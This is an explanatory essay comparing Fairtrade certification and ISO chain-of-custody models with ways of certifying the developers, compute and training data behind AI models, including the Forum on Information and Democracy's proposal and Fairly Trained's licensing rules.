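# Tracing AI systems to their producers: whether a Fairtrade-style mark can show which training runs and data stand behind a model

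## The Max Havelaar label and the proposal to copy it for AI

Fairtrade is a certification system for goods such as coffee, cocoa and bananas. One organisation writes rules on how farmers work and what buyers pay them, another checks that farmers and traders follow the rules, and companies that sell the goods can then print a mark on the packet. The first mark of this kind, the Max Havelaar label, appeared in Dutch shops in 1988.

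Buyers of AI systems, like coffee drinkers, often can't tell who produced what they bought. A hospital or bank that uses an AI system (a *deployer*) knows which company sold it the system, but usually not which company trained the underlying model, on which computers, or from what data. Since 2024, campaigners have proposed a mark for AI modelled on Fairtrade's. How much a deployer could learn from such a mark depends on what the coffee label did and on how companies make AI systems.

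### A label any roaster could use

The idea for the label came from UCIRI (the Unión de Comunidades Indígenas de la Región del Istmo), a coffee cooperative in Oaxaca, in southern Mexico. Indigenous smallholders had set it up to bypass local traders who paid little for their beans. Frans van der Hoff, a Dutch missionary priest, worked with them. The farmers wanted a reasonable price. "We don't need help; we are not beggars," said Isaías Martínez Morales of UCIRI, according to *Establishment Max Havelaar*, a page from the Dutch history project Canon van Nederland.

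In 1985, on a trip home, van der Hoff met Nico Roozen at Utrecht railway station. Roozen handled business development at Solidaridad, a church-based development agency. A Dutch importer had brought in fairly traded coffee from Guatemala in 1973 (Guinness World Records, *First "fair trade" coffee label*), but such coffee sold mostly in "world shops", which activists ran and sympathisers visited. According to *RIP Father Frans von Hoff*, an obituary by a current and a former Fairtrade executive (Hawrylyshyn and Lamb, 2024), the two men first considered persuading the biggest Dutch coffee company to buy some of its beans on fair terms, or starting their own coffee brand. They settled on a mark that any company could use if it met the standard.

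The main innovation was a label that competing firms could all put on their packets, even if they didn't care much about the cause. A brand covers only one company's goods. The label also suited the mood among Dutch activists. According to a University of Amsterdam (2018) summary of his findings, the historian Peter van Dam argues that they turned to the market because their attempts to change trade policy kept failing while their boycotts worked surprisingly well.

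Roozen, van der Hoff and their colleagues founded the Max Havelaar Foundation in May 1988, naming it after an 1860 novel about the exploitation of people in the Dutch East Indies. The first labelled coffee went on sale on 15 November. UCIRI supplied it, Van Weely imported it and Neuteboom roasted it. Accounts differ on whether it went straight into supermarkets or started in the world shops. By early 1989, 65% of Dutch consumers knew the label, according to Canon van Nederland. But after a year its share of the coffee market was just under 3%, according to WFTO-Europe, a fair trade association.

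Activists in other countries copied the label, and each national organisation applied its own standards, according to Fairtrade America's *Celebrating 20 Years of Fairtrade International*. In 1997, 17 national groups founded a common body, now called Fairtrade International. It took charge of writing uniform standards, approving new products and setting minimum prices, according to Canon van Nederland.

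### What the buyer cannot taste

Economists sort goods by how easily a buyer can judge them. A shopper can judge a shirt before buying it and a restaurant after eating there. If a buyer can't judge a good even after using it, economists call it a *credence good*. Fair trade coffee seems an obvious example, because it tastes the same whatever the farmer earned. The buyer has to take someone's word for how the farmer was paid, and the Max Havelaar label supplied a credible party to vouch for it.

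An expert hired by the buyer could verify the quality of an ordinary credence good. In *Are Fair Trade Goods Credence Goods?* (2010), Balineau and Dufeu class fair trade goods as "indeterminate" because, they argue, the experts themselves disagree about the right standards and how well they work. This matters for an AI label because a certifier can uncover hidden facts about a model but can't certify compliance with a standard that nobody has agreed on.

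The Fairtrade mark involves three parties. The *standard-setter*, Fairtrade International, writes the rules and owns the trademark. The *certifier*, the company FLOCERT, inspects farmers and traders and grants or withdraws certification. The *licensed seller* signs a contract for the right to print the mark on a product. Fairtrade International also did the inspections until 2003, when it moved them to FLOCERT to make them independent of rule-writing, though it is still FLOCERT's sole shareholder. FLOCERT (2026) reported 3,492 audits in 2025, for about 6,000 customers.

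Passing inspection does not automatically allow a company to use the mark. According to FLOCERT's *Get certified*, the company also needs a separate contract with Fairtrade International or its national member. A shop that only sells finished packs needs no certification, but Fairtrade International's *Become a Fairtrade licensee and use our Mark on your products* requires every party in a licensee's supply chain, from the farmers to the last trader, to hold a certificate. The company showing the mark may therefore never have met the people the mark is about. This is also common in AI, where the firm selling a system often did not train the model inside it.

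### How a company makes an AI system

The model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical formula. It takes in text as numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers stored inside it, called *weights*, and predicts what text should follow. The weights are random at the start and the predictions are gibberish, so making a model means finding better weights.

A *developer*, the organisation that trains the model, starts by collecting data. It copies text, images and computer code from the web, licenses more from publishers, and removes duplicates and junk. People then work on much of this material by hand. Partnership on AI's *AI and Human Rights* explains that data workers label, categorise and moderate it so that AI systems can use it. Others write example answers or rate the answers a model gives. These workers are the closest equivalent in AI to coffee pickers, and many of them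 work for outside contractors.

The next step is the *training run*. A program gives the model a passage of text, has it predict the next word, and compares the prediction with the actual next word. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips working in parallel. The largest runs of 2025 probably took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Along the way, the program saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*. The last checkpoint is the product, a set of files full of numbers, and nobody can tell which books went into training just by reading the files.

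The result is a *base model*, which few deployers use as it stands. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, and it can turn a predictor of text into a helpful assistant or a specialist in insurance claims. The original developer can do it, as can any other company that obtains the weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one, so that the new model picks up much of the old one's behaviour without necessarily containing any of its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international team, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A mark that covered only the first big run would therefore leave out a growing part of what makes a model useful.

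The last stage is deployment. An operator loads the weights onto servers, adds standing instructions, filters and perhaps a search tool, and answers customers' requests over the internet. In this arrangement the customer never receives the weights, unlike a coffee buyer, who at least has the beans to examine.

A deployer can learn a lot about how well an AI system works by testing it thoroughly, but ordinary use will not reveal whether the developer had permission to use the data or who labelled it. In that respect an AI system is a credence good, like Max Havelaar coffee.

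### Hashes and signatures

Files have one advantage over beans, in that anyone can check whether two of them are identical. The check uses a *hash*, a short code that a fixed formula computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used formula, gives a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Capitalizing one letter changes the whole code beyond recognition. A file of several hundred gigabytes gets a code of the same length, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code as the first.

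A *digital signature* identifies who vouches for the file. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key it keeps secret and a public key it shares with everyone. When a developer finishes a model, it can compute the hash of the weights and sign that hash with its private key. A hospital that downloads the weights computes their hash and uses the developer's public key to check the signature against that hash. The check succeeds only if the hospital has exactly the file the developer signed, so changing even one weight would make it fail.

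The hospital still does not know whether the developer is honest, because a developer can sign a statement that it trained only on licensed books even if it did not. The signature works like a seal on a sack of coffee, which shows that nobody has opened the sack since the farmer tied it. Someone still has to visit the farm to check that the farmer put the right beans in.

### The Forum's proposal

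The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) is the fullest attempt to apply the Fairtrade model to AI. The Forum implements an intergovernmental partnership on information and democracy that 54 states had endorsed when the paper appeared. Marta Cantero Gamito, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, first suggested a Fairtrade for AI while working on an earlier Forum report. Katharina Zuegel of the Forum then developed the idea into a paper, with money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

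The economic argument comes from George Akerlof's work on used cars. When buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they judge by price, good cars stop being profitable to sell, and the quality of the cars on sale falls. The Forum thinks the same can happen with AI, and that a certificate would let the makers of better systems stand out. It also wanted a scheme that could work in countries with weak AI laws or none, and in which the industry would not define good AI.

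The mark would identify "public interest AI" among systems that people use directly, mainly large language models. It would certify both the system and its *provider*, the company that adapts a model and offers it to users. It would not cover the developers of the underlying foundation models. The Forum chose this scope because the mark is meant to help users, who choose between finished systems. The OECD had also told the Forum that narrow standards add more than all-encompassing ones. A second scheme could follow for foundation models, to help providers choose which to build on.

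This line is awkward for anyone who wants to trace a model to its origins, because the main training run, and with it most of the data and computing, belongs to the developer. Some of the Forum's criteria still cover the developer's work, since the provider must disclose data sources and show that everyone who worked on the system, including data labellers, was paid fairly. A small firm that has fine-tuned someone else's model will often be unable to find out where the data came from or what the workers were paid. The problem is milder for a company that trains and sells its own models, which also counts as a provider under the definition the paper borrows from the EU's AI Act. For other providers, the second scheme looks more like a precondition of the first than an optional extra.

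There are 21 minimum criteria, eleven for the provider and ten for the system. Among other things, the provider must have a public human rights policy, disclose its owners and financing, protect whistleblowers, give public interest representatives real decision-making power, and publish an assessment of its environmental impact. The system must serve a purpose in the public interest, treat the creators of its data fairly, respect privacy, and be open to regulators and vetted researchers. An auditor could check some of this quickly from documents, but other parts require judgement, and the Forum's paper leaves one disagreement unresolved. Fairly Trained, an existing certifier of training data, does not accept a developer's claim of "fair use" under copyright law as a substitute for consent or a licence, while others do. The criteria therefore contain the same indeterminacy that economists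 found in fair trade.

The Forum left safety and cybersecurity off the list to keep the scheme narrow. It argues that if the public takes part in developing a system, decisions about its safety will already reflect the public interest. This seems optimistic, because a panel of citizens can say which risks it is willing to accept but is unlikely to find a security flaw.

The grade would be yes or no, as with Fairtrade. The Forum considered scales, such as the letter grades of the Nutri-Score food label, but preferred a binary mark because users can grasp it at once and governments can write it into their purchasing rules. A binary mark gives less detail. A system with the mark has met every minimum, but a system without it may have failed on its data or on the make-up of its provider's board, or the provider may never have applied.

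The Forum wants an independent non-profit to run the AI label, with half its representation from the Global South and with users, researchers, journalists and civil society groups included. Companies and governments would have a say but no veto. The paper compares the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber and gives industry one of three equal chambers, with Fairtrade's French branch, which gives industry one board seat in sixteen. The Forum prefers the French model. To limit industry influence, it would also keep standard-setting away from the official standards bodies, where it fears AI companies would dominate. To get certified, a provider would first assess itself, mainly to learn what the standard requires, and an accredited outside body would then decide. Audits, a complaints channel and a public register would follow, with penalties ranging from a warning to loss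 of the mark.

Grants and government money would pay for the launch. After that, the scheme would take money from industry. Each certified provider would pay a fee to the organisation that owns the scheme, on top of what it pays the certifier, and companies above a certain turnover could owe the fee every year. However, *Exploring the creation of a voluntary certification mechanism for public interest AI* (2024) records that when the Forum took the idea to a workshop in Paris in November 2024, participants warned against depending financially on industry.

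The paper also notes that the Fairtrade label guarantees that farmers produced the original goods under fair conditions, but not the values of everyone between the farm and the shop. FLOCERT nevertheless requires exporters, importers, manufacturers and distributors to be certified too, and these later checks support the guarantee about the farm. An AI mark could work the same way, for example by guaranteeing only the data while placing duties on everyone who later handles the model.

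### What has come of it

Very little has come of the proposal so far. *Exploring a voluntary certification mechanism for public interest AI* (2024), the Forum on Information and Democracy's announcement of its paper, named the AI Action Summit of February 2025 as a possible place to start building the scheme. At the Paris workshop, which brought together a board member of the FSC and a senior policy director from Microsoft, nobody was sure what the standards should be. The participants advised starting with something niche and letting it grow. In April 2026 Zuegel was still calling for certification "analogous to fair trade labels", according to the meeting summary of the Forum's *Workstream on Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (2026). The Forum's website lists the 2024 paper as a policy brief, and none of the three workstreams it advertises is about certification.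 There is no sign that anyone has run the pilot proposed at the end of the paper.

Others have taken up parts of the idea. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification in addition to law and technical standards, but says it will change little unless buyers, regulators and investors use it in their decisions. Fairwork's *Certification FAQs* describe a working scheme, run from the University of Oxford, that awards badges to companies for how they treat workers in their AI supply chains. The audit reports stay confidential unless the company chooses to publish them. Digital Watch's *Human made labels emerge as industries react to AI expansion* reports that at least eight projects hope to make a mark as familiar as Fair Trade's, but to identify books, films and other work made without AI.

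The hospital could not learn from any of these where its model came from. Even the Forum's 21 criteria, which cover board seats and whistleblowers, do not cover which machines did the training. A deployer interested in origins would want a certifier to trace the model's developer, compute and data. Tracing the developer means identifying which organisation ran the training and whose base model it started from, if any. Tracing the compute means establishing which computers carried out the run, where they were and how much work they did. Tracing the data includes finding out who supplied it, on what terms, and who labelled it.

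## Deciding what the mark promises

Before a certifier can trace a model's developer, compute or data, the standard-setter has to decide what the mark will promise about them. "Traceable" coffee can mean that the beans in a packet grew on one named farm, that they grew on certified farms that aren't identified, or only that the company bought as much certified coffee as it sold under the mark. Under the last, weakest promise, a packet with the mark may contain no certified coffee. Fairtrade allows the equivalent for chocolate, but not for coffee.

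### The five models of ISO 22095

A *chain of custody* is the set of rules and records that connects a certified input with the product on sale. Certification schemes for food, timber and minerals describe theirs in different words, although they rely on the same few arrangements. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2020), better known by its number, ISO 22095, offers them a shared vocabulary. (ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies.) It distinguishes five models:

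- *Identity preserved*: the material comes from a single source, and nobody mixes it with anything else on the way. The packet can name the farm.
- *Segregated*: material from different certified sources may mix, but never with uncertified material. All the coffee is certified, but the buyer may not know whose it is.
- *Controlled blending*: a producer mixes certified and uncertified material in a known proportion, so that every packet contains, say, 30% certified beans.
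- *Mass balance*: certified and uncertified material mix, and the company sells no more as certified than it bought. The proportion holds only on average, and a given packet may contain no certified beans.
- *Book and claim*: certificates trade separately from the goods. A farmer can sell the coffee to one company and the certificate to another, and the owner of the certificate makes the claim.

In a 2020 article for BSI, the British standards body, Adrian Henriques, who led the work on the standard, ranks the models in this order, from strongest to weakest. When a supply chain uses several of them, only the weakest can describe the whole chain.

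In January 2026 ISO published a detailed part on each of the two weakest chain-of-custody models. Part 2 of *Chain of custody* (2026) covers mass balance. A company using mass balance must draw a boundary, such as one factory or several, and set a period within which its certified purchases and sales have to balance. The company cannot pass certified status to another company without also passing on some material.

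Book and claim, the subject of Part 3 of ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), removes that restriction. On the electricity grid, the usual example, nobody can steer power from a wind farm to a particular house, so the wind farm gets a certificate for each unit it generates and can sell the certificate to anyone on the market. The buyer "retires" the certificate, so that nobody can use it again, and may then claim to have used wind power. A certificate from elsewhere can't show whether a particular pill is safe, and ISO warns that this model is unsuitable for tracing the safety of food or medicines.

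Both new parts separate item-based expectations, which concern what is physically in a product, from market-based ones, which are roughly that the purchase supports certified production somewhere. Controlled blending satisfies both, at least for the certified share, while mass balance and book-and-claim satisfy only the market-based kind. That may be enough for a shopper who wants cocoa farmers to earn more, but a hospital that wants to know what data its model was trained on has an item-based expectation.

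### Fairtrade's rules for traders

Fairtrade's Trader Standard (2024) applies to companies that buy and sell Fairtrade goods. It defines traceability as the ability to trace "the history, application and/or location of a product" and treats paperwork and physical goods separately.

The paperwork rules apply to everyone. The certifier gives each company a unique customer number, called a FLO-ID, which identifies the company but doesn't prove that it is certified. For every transaction, the certifier must be able to find the names and FLO-IDs of the traders, the dates, the quantity and form of the goods, and the payment of the Fairtrade price and premium. The premium is an extra sum that farmers' organisations invest in their business or community. Each company must also keep records, including recipes and yields, that trace any output back to its inputs. A coffee roaster, for example, should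 be able to show which green beans went into a batch and how much weight they lost.

*Cocoa Traceability Case Study* (Stoop, Ramanan and colleagues, 2021) describes how FLOCERT checks these records. The buyer enters each purchase on an online platform, Fairtrace, and the seller confirms the volume, price, premium and date. Auditors then compare the entries with the trader's contracts, invoices and shipping documents and with the cooperative's weighing receipts and member lists. To invent a sale, the buyer and seller would have to lie consistently. Auditors also compare the volume of cocoa at a depot with the area its farmers cultivate, because a hectare can yield only a limited amount.

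For most products, companies must also keep Fairtrade goods physically separate from other goods at every stage and be able to identify them in storage, transport and processing. Fairtrade says all its coffee, bananas and flowers meet this rule. Cocoa, cane sugar, tea and fruit juice are exempt, as are some cotton and gold. Traders in exempt products can still keep Fairtrade goods separate, and they may advertise this only if they do.

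The exemption exists because of how chocolate factories work. Stoop and colleagues report that large chocolate makers process cocoa around the clock, using nearly the same recipe for everything and adding minor ingredients at the end. To keep Fairtrade cocoa separate, they would have to stop the line or switch entirely to Fairtrade. After consulting producers and traders, Fairtrade concluded that making separation compulsory would reduce demand and hurt the farmers it was meant to help. It also suspected that companies have a fixed budget for good causes, so money spent on separate silos would not go to farmers.

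Companies that use the exemption must follow mass-balance rules instead:

- They cannot sell more as Fairtrade than they bought as Fairtrade, after allowing for losses in processing. Under Rainforest Alliance's *Traceability Annex* (2025), the rules of another certification scheme, 100 tonnes of certified cocoa beans support the sale of 82 tonnes of cocoa liquor, the paste from which factories make chocolate.
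- They must buy before they sell. FLOCERT's *Mass Balance requirements* puts this as a balance that has to stay positive at all times.
- They must replace like with like. A company selling Fairtrade chocolate made from fine cocoa can't cover the sale by buying poor Fairtrade beans.
- They must normally bring the Fairtrade input to the same site that processes the Fairtrade output. Cocoa and sugar companies can get permission to balance a whole group of sites instead, in which case the marked chocolate may come from a factory that never received a Fairtrade bean.

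Sellers of cocoa, sugar and tea must state in their sales documents whether the goods are segregated or under mass balance. For shoppers, an arrow beside the Mark points to an explanation on the back of the packet.

Foods with several ingredients raise another question, which is how much of the product has to be Fairtrade. Companies must use the Fairtrade version of every ingredient that is available as Fairtrade. In total, at least 20% of the ingredients, by weight or volume before processing, must be Fairtrade, and the packet must give the percentage unless national law forbids it. The standard works through an ice cream:

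| Ingredient | Share of the recipe | Counts as Fairtrade |
|---|---|---|
| Fairtrade sugar | 20% | 20% |
| Fairtrade cocoa | 10% | 10% |
| Cookies, half of whose content is Fairtrade | 9% | 4.5% |
| Organic almonds, unavailable as Fairtrade | 3% | 0% |
| Fairtrade vanilla | 2% | 2% |
| Total | | 36.5% |

The ice cream passes easily. But sugar and cocoa don't have to be kept separate from non-Fairtrade supplies, so the ingredients behind 30 of the 36.5 percentage points may be Fairtrade only in the accounts. Of the ingredients listed as wholly Fairtrade, only the vanilla, 2% of the recipe, would normally have to come physically from Fairtrade farmers.

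Fairtrade has a separate mark for products in which all of one commodity is Fairtrade, such as all the cocoa in a biscuit, even if the other ingredients are not. Here too, a company can meet this requirement for cocoa, sugar, tea and juice by buying an equivalent volume of the Fairtrade commodity.

### The same promises for a model

A standard-setter for AI could not simply adopt ISO 22095. The standard excludes services as final outputs, so it fits a model customers download better than one they use over the internet. ISO also cautions that a chain of custody alone cannot support a claim about a product. Somebody first has to define the characteristic the chain should preserve, such as "the copyright holder agreed" or "the person who labelled this earned a living wage".

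ISO's *Chaîne de contrôle* (2019), the public draft of the standard, distinguishes facts about production that change the product, such as cooking food at a low temperature, from those that normally don't, such as the absence of child labour. Consent and pay are of the second kind, as is fair pay for coffee, so the buyer of a model depends on records to check them.

Applied to training data, the five models would give these promises:

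| Model | What the mark would promise about the data |
|---|---|
| Identity preserved | All of it came from one named source, such as a single publisher's archive |
| Segregated | All of it came from certified suppliers, whom the mark need not name |
| Controlled blending | A stated share of it came from certified suppliers |
| Mass balance | The developer acquired enough certified data to match what it sells as certified |
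| Book and claim | The developer paid for certified data, which it may never have used |

Few developers could train a general-purpose model on a single source. Rainforest Alliance has a variant called "mixed identity preserved", in which a product contains material from several certified farms and the records show which ones. For AI, that would mean a complete list of certified datasets. This version of the strongest promise is more realistic, and a certifier could still check whether a particular archive went into the model.

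Segregation has to hold for every stage of training. If a developer fine-tunes a base model of unknown origin on certified data, the resulting model isn't segregated. Rainforest Alliance lets companies downgrade a product, for example from segregation to mass balance, but never upgrade it, and an AI scheme would need the same rule.

The strong promises fit the developer and the compute more naturally. Each checkpoint comes from a particular training run, for which one organisation is normally responsible, so the mark can name that organisation. A segregated promise about the compute would be that every computer used in the run was on an approved list. Book and claim could not show where those computers were, but it would suit a promise about their electricity, which the grid mixes anyway.

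A single mark could combine all these, with a strong promise about the developer and a weak one about the data. But under Henriques's rule, the whole would have to be described by its weakest model. Stating each promise separately, as Fairtrade partly does with its arrow, would be more informative.

### One trillion tokens out of ten

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words). The developer licensed 1 trillion from certified publishers and copied the other 9 trillion from the web without permission. What could a mark certify about this model?

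The mark could not promise segregation. The developer could qualify by training only on the licensed trillion, but the model would probably be weaker because it would be trained on a tenth as much text.

A controlled-blending mark could state that 10% of the training data was licensed. This would be true of every copy of the model, because the copies are identical, which makes a model easier to describe than a batch of blended coffee. At 10%, the model would fail a minimum like Fairtrade's 20%. But developers can train a model on the same text more than once. Suppose the collection holds 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains on the licensed text three times and everything else once. The run then processes 12 trillion tokens, of which 3 trillion, or 25%, are licensed, so the model passes even though the developer hasn't licensed any more text. A standard-setter would have to specify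 whether the percentage is of the text in the collection or of the text processed in training, counting repeats.

Neither figure measures how much the licensed text contributed to the model. Even a small set of carefully written examples near the end of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The ice cream percentage has a similar weakness, since 2% vanilla accounts for more than 2% of the taste. But the vanilla is physically present in the ice cream, and a manufacturer could in principle leave it out of the next batch and keep everything else the same.

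Mass balance is a worse fit for AI models. If a chocolate company buys 10,000 tonnes of cocoa beans, 1,000 of them Fairtrade, it can sell a tenth of its chocolate as Fairtrade. Nobody knows which bars contain the Fairtrade beans, but each bar uses up some beans, so it makes sense to match a tenth of the bars with a tenth of the beans.

If a tenth of the training text is licensed, there is no corresponding tenth of the model to certify. Every passage adjusts the same weights, so no group of weights comes only from the licensed publishers' text. The developer could declare that one customer in ten gets the certified version, but that customer would receive the same file as the other nine. An unlicensed novel in the training data would have contributed as much to the marked copies as to the unmarked ones.

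A defender of mass balance could reply that marked chocolate may also contain only ordinary cocoa, and that Fairtrade accepts this because the farmers have sold their 1,000 tonnes on better terms. To sell more Fairtrade chocolate, the company must buy more Fairtrade beans, so each extra sale helps a farmer. On this view, the mark is a way of directing money, and it shouldn't matter where the beans, or the words, end up.

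This argument works for cocoa because the beans run out. A company that has turned 100 tonnes of certified beans into 82 tonnes of liquor and sold it has nothing left to sell as certified, whereas a developer that has trained on a licensed archive still has the archive and can train more models on it at no extra data cost unless the licence forbids it. The finished model is also easy to copy, and the developer can sell access to a thousand customers or a million. There is no conversion factor from tokens to sales, so a rule that outputs must not exceed inputs doesn't limit anything. A "buy before you sell" rule wouldn't limit sales either, because one purchase would satisfy it indefinitely.

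The ban on selling the same goods twice also loses its justification for data. Rainforest Alliance forbids a farm to sell the same 100 tonnes of coffee once as organic and again under the Alliance's own standard, but a publisher that licenses one archive to ten developers is doing ordinary business.

A standard-setter could restore scarcity by contract, requiring a new licence for every model, every year or every million users. The ledger would then count licences rather than tonnes, and more sales would again mean more money for the suppliers. Fairtrade's other rules could be adapted too. "Same site" could become "same training run", so that a company couldn't license books for a small model and put the mark on a large one. "Like for like" would stop it from licensing a trillion tokens of cheap product descriptions to cover its use of novels. Such a scheme might pay authors fairly, but a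 deployer would still learn very little from the mark about what data its model was trained on.

### How a model differs from a sack of coffee

Files are easy to copy, which makes quantities harder to control but other parts of certification easier. Certified and uncertified files can sit on the same disk without contaminating each other, and a hash can tell them apart, which no test can do for sacks of beans. An AI certifier could therefore concentrate on the companies that alter the file, whereas FLOCERT has to check every warehouse where someone could swap the goods.

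Until training starts, a developer can also undo the mixing by filtering out the uncertified documents, provided each document carries a record of its source. AI developers therefore can't use the chocolate makers' excuse for mass balance, that separation would stop the production line. A developer that declines to segregate its data is more likely to be short of certified data, or unwilling to pay for it. Unlike coffee, the data isn't consumed when it is used, so an auditor can examine it years later if someone kept it.

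The problem gets harder after training. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) name four properties that existing tools secure for ordinary software but not for AI. They say this is difficult because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from explicit instructions that people can read, and nobody can work out what a model will do by inspecting its weights.

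*Verifiability* means that anyone can check that a product is what its producer claims, without having to trust the producer. An outsider can verify some ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and checking that the hash matches. This doesn't work for a large model, because two runs of the same training procedure give slightly different weights. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody can therefore tell from a checkpoint's hash how the checkpoint was made. If an intruder tampers with a training run, the developer may sign the result in good faith, and the signature will be valid.

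Coffee isn't verifiable in this sense either, but a cooperative's auditor can use physical limits, such as the yield of a hectare. Text has no comparable limit, because a computer can generate or copy a trillion tokens without any author's involvement. Some steps in making a model, however, are more repeatable than coffee processing. Cleaning a dataset or converting a finished model to another format can give the same result every time, so a certifier can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus propose doing this wherever possible, which would leave only the training to be verified by other means.

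*Versioning* means being able to specify an exact combination of parts that work together and restore it later. Unlike a sealed packet of coffee, an AI system has parts that change separately. An adapter, a small file of extra weights produced by fine-tuning, works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. A search index works only with the model that converted the documents into numbers. Cesarano and Monperrus found that no standard file records these dependencies and no tool enforces them. Companies that offer a model over the internet can also replace it without telling customers. A standard-setter therefore has to choose between certifying a file, which is easy to identify but may be only one part of the product, and certifying the whole assembly, which might need a new certificate whenever a part changes.

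*Observability* means that a change in a system's behaviour shows up in its monitoring, and that the operator can tell which part caused it. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine an assistant whose answers get worse during a fortnight in which its operator rebuilt the search index after a model update, tightened a filter and edited the standing instructions. Nothing crashes, response times look normal, and nobody can tell which change caused the problem. Someone could likewise replace a certified part of a marked system with an uncertified one without anyone noticing. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that the operator attach to each answer the identifiers of the model, instructions, index and filters that produced it, a remedy with no equivalent in coffee. Mainstream software for running models does not yet do this.

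*Traceability* here means that someone can list and verify everything a product was made from and everything made from it. Knowing what was made from it matters when an ingredient turns out to be bad. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to those models, and nobody could produce a full list of them. A food company that discovered a bad ingredient would look up which batches contained it and recall them.

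Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI is harder to trace than ordinary software because a model can have several parents, such as a base model and a dataset, while a program has only one. This seems overstated, since they themselves list source files, a compiler and other packages among a program's inputs, and a coffee blend also has many origins. Models differ because their inputs can't be separated out after training. A food company can recall the batches that contain a bad ingredient and keep selling the others, but a developer can't remove one set of images from the weights, and every copy of the model is affected.

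Tracing could also extend to the software used to build and run an AI system. In the same study, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for this purpose. The projects depended, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 software packages, and the whole collection contained about 392 million lines of code. Almost four-fifths of the code came from indirect dependencies that nobody had deliberately chosen. Fairtrade doesn't trace the roasting machines or the sacks, and an AI mark concerned with data and training runs could likewise leave out most of this software. Its issuer would then need to say so, because a buyer worried about security might assume that "traceable" covered the software too.

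### What speaks for each promise

Preserving identity is the only approach that would have helped in the LAION case. If a publisher withdraws from a scheme, or someone finds patient records in a dataset, a certifier with a complete list can identify the affected models. The obstacle is secrecy. Cesarano and Monperrus note that data licences may forbid disclosure, that developers regard their training methods as trade secrets, and that openness may invite lawsuits. A developer could show the list only to the certifier. This would keep it from competitors, but the deployer would have to rely on the certifier to act on it.

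Segregation suits a yes-or-no mark like the one the Forum on Information and Democracy proposed. It is easy to explain and doesn't require the developer to name its suppliers publicly. It also suits a deployer that wants to avoid unlicensed data altogether. But one small uncertified dataset at any stage disqualifies the model, and if hardly any developers can earn the mark, buyers will have few certified models to choose from.

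Controlled blending works better if the aim is to get large developers to start licensing. A developer with 10% licensed data would have a reason to reach 20%, and the standard-setter could raise the minimum as more certified data became available. Fairtrade's rule that companies must use every available Fairtrade ingredient could stop developers from settling at the minimum. A deployer worried about copyright would gain little, since a model with 20% licensed data still has 80% of unknown status. A narrower promise, modelled on Fairtrade's mark for a single commodity, might serve that deployer better. The developer could show that all the books, or all the medical records, in the training data came from certified suppliers and make no claim about the rest.

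The case for mass balance is strongest when the certified input gets used up. Text can be reused, but a developer has to pay for every hour that a data worker spends rating a model's answers. A labelling company with certified working conditions could sell to developers that also use uncertified contractors, and the amount of certified work they bought would limit the claims they could make. This is close to what Fairtrade does for cocoa farmers, but the match is imperfect because developers can reuse the ratings.

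Book and claim would let a developer support authors or data workers whose material it couldn't trace, or didn't use. It would be cheap to run, and small suppliers could take part without selling directly to a large laboratory. It would also be the easiest promise to misunderstand. ISO's warning about food and medicines applies to AI whenever the buyer cares about the contents. For example, a hospital couldn't use a certificate for someone else's data to find out whether its model learned from stolen patient records.

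All five depend on what happens at the source. Fairtrade told Stoop and colleagues that traceability systems will not solve child labour or farmers' poverty, and that child labour calls for monitoring in the communities where it is a risk. Even where Fairtrade permits mass balance, it generally requires cooperatives to keep their members' cocoa strictly separate until the first sale. In Côte d'Ivoire, cooperatives may also buy cocoa from outsiders, and if that cocoa were mixed with the certified beans, later records would count it as certified, however carefully they were kept. A scheme for AI also needs a reliable check when someone first declares a dataset certified.

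## Certifying where the training data came from

Two groups contribute to AI much as farmers contribute to coffee. Writers, musicians, photographers and programmers made the works that developers train on, and data workers label those works or rate a model's answers. The creators mostly complain that nobody asked their permission. The data workers know they are working for the AI industry, and they complain about pay, stress and insecure contracts. Two existing schemes address these concerns separately, with Fairly Trained certifying consent and Fairwork certifying working conditions.

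### What Fairly Trained requires

Ed Newton-Rex, a computer scientist and composer, left the image-generator company Stability AI in November 2023 because it trained on copyrighted work without permission. He explained in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright* that people then asked him which companies did not do this, and that a certificate seemed the quickest way to answer. In January 2024 he launched Fairly Trained, a non-profit, with nine companies already certified.

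Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* allows four kinds of training data:

- material that someone with the necessary rights gave the developer for training, under a contract
- material under an open licence that suits the purpose
- material in the public domain everywhere in the world
- material that the developer fully owns.

Requiring a work to be in the public domain everywhere excludes some works that are out of copyright in the developer's own country. George Orwell died in 1950, so British copyright in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* ran out at the end of 2020, but American copyright lasts until the end of 2044. A developer in London therefore could not count the novel as public domain. Fairly Trained rejects claims of "fair use", the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, because it takes reliance on the doctrine as a sign that the rights-holders did not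 agree.

In ISO 22095's terms, this is segregation, so any model that the developer builds on has to meet the same requirements. So does any model that produced *synthetic data*, which is text, images or sound that a developer generates for training.

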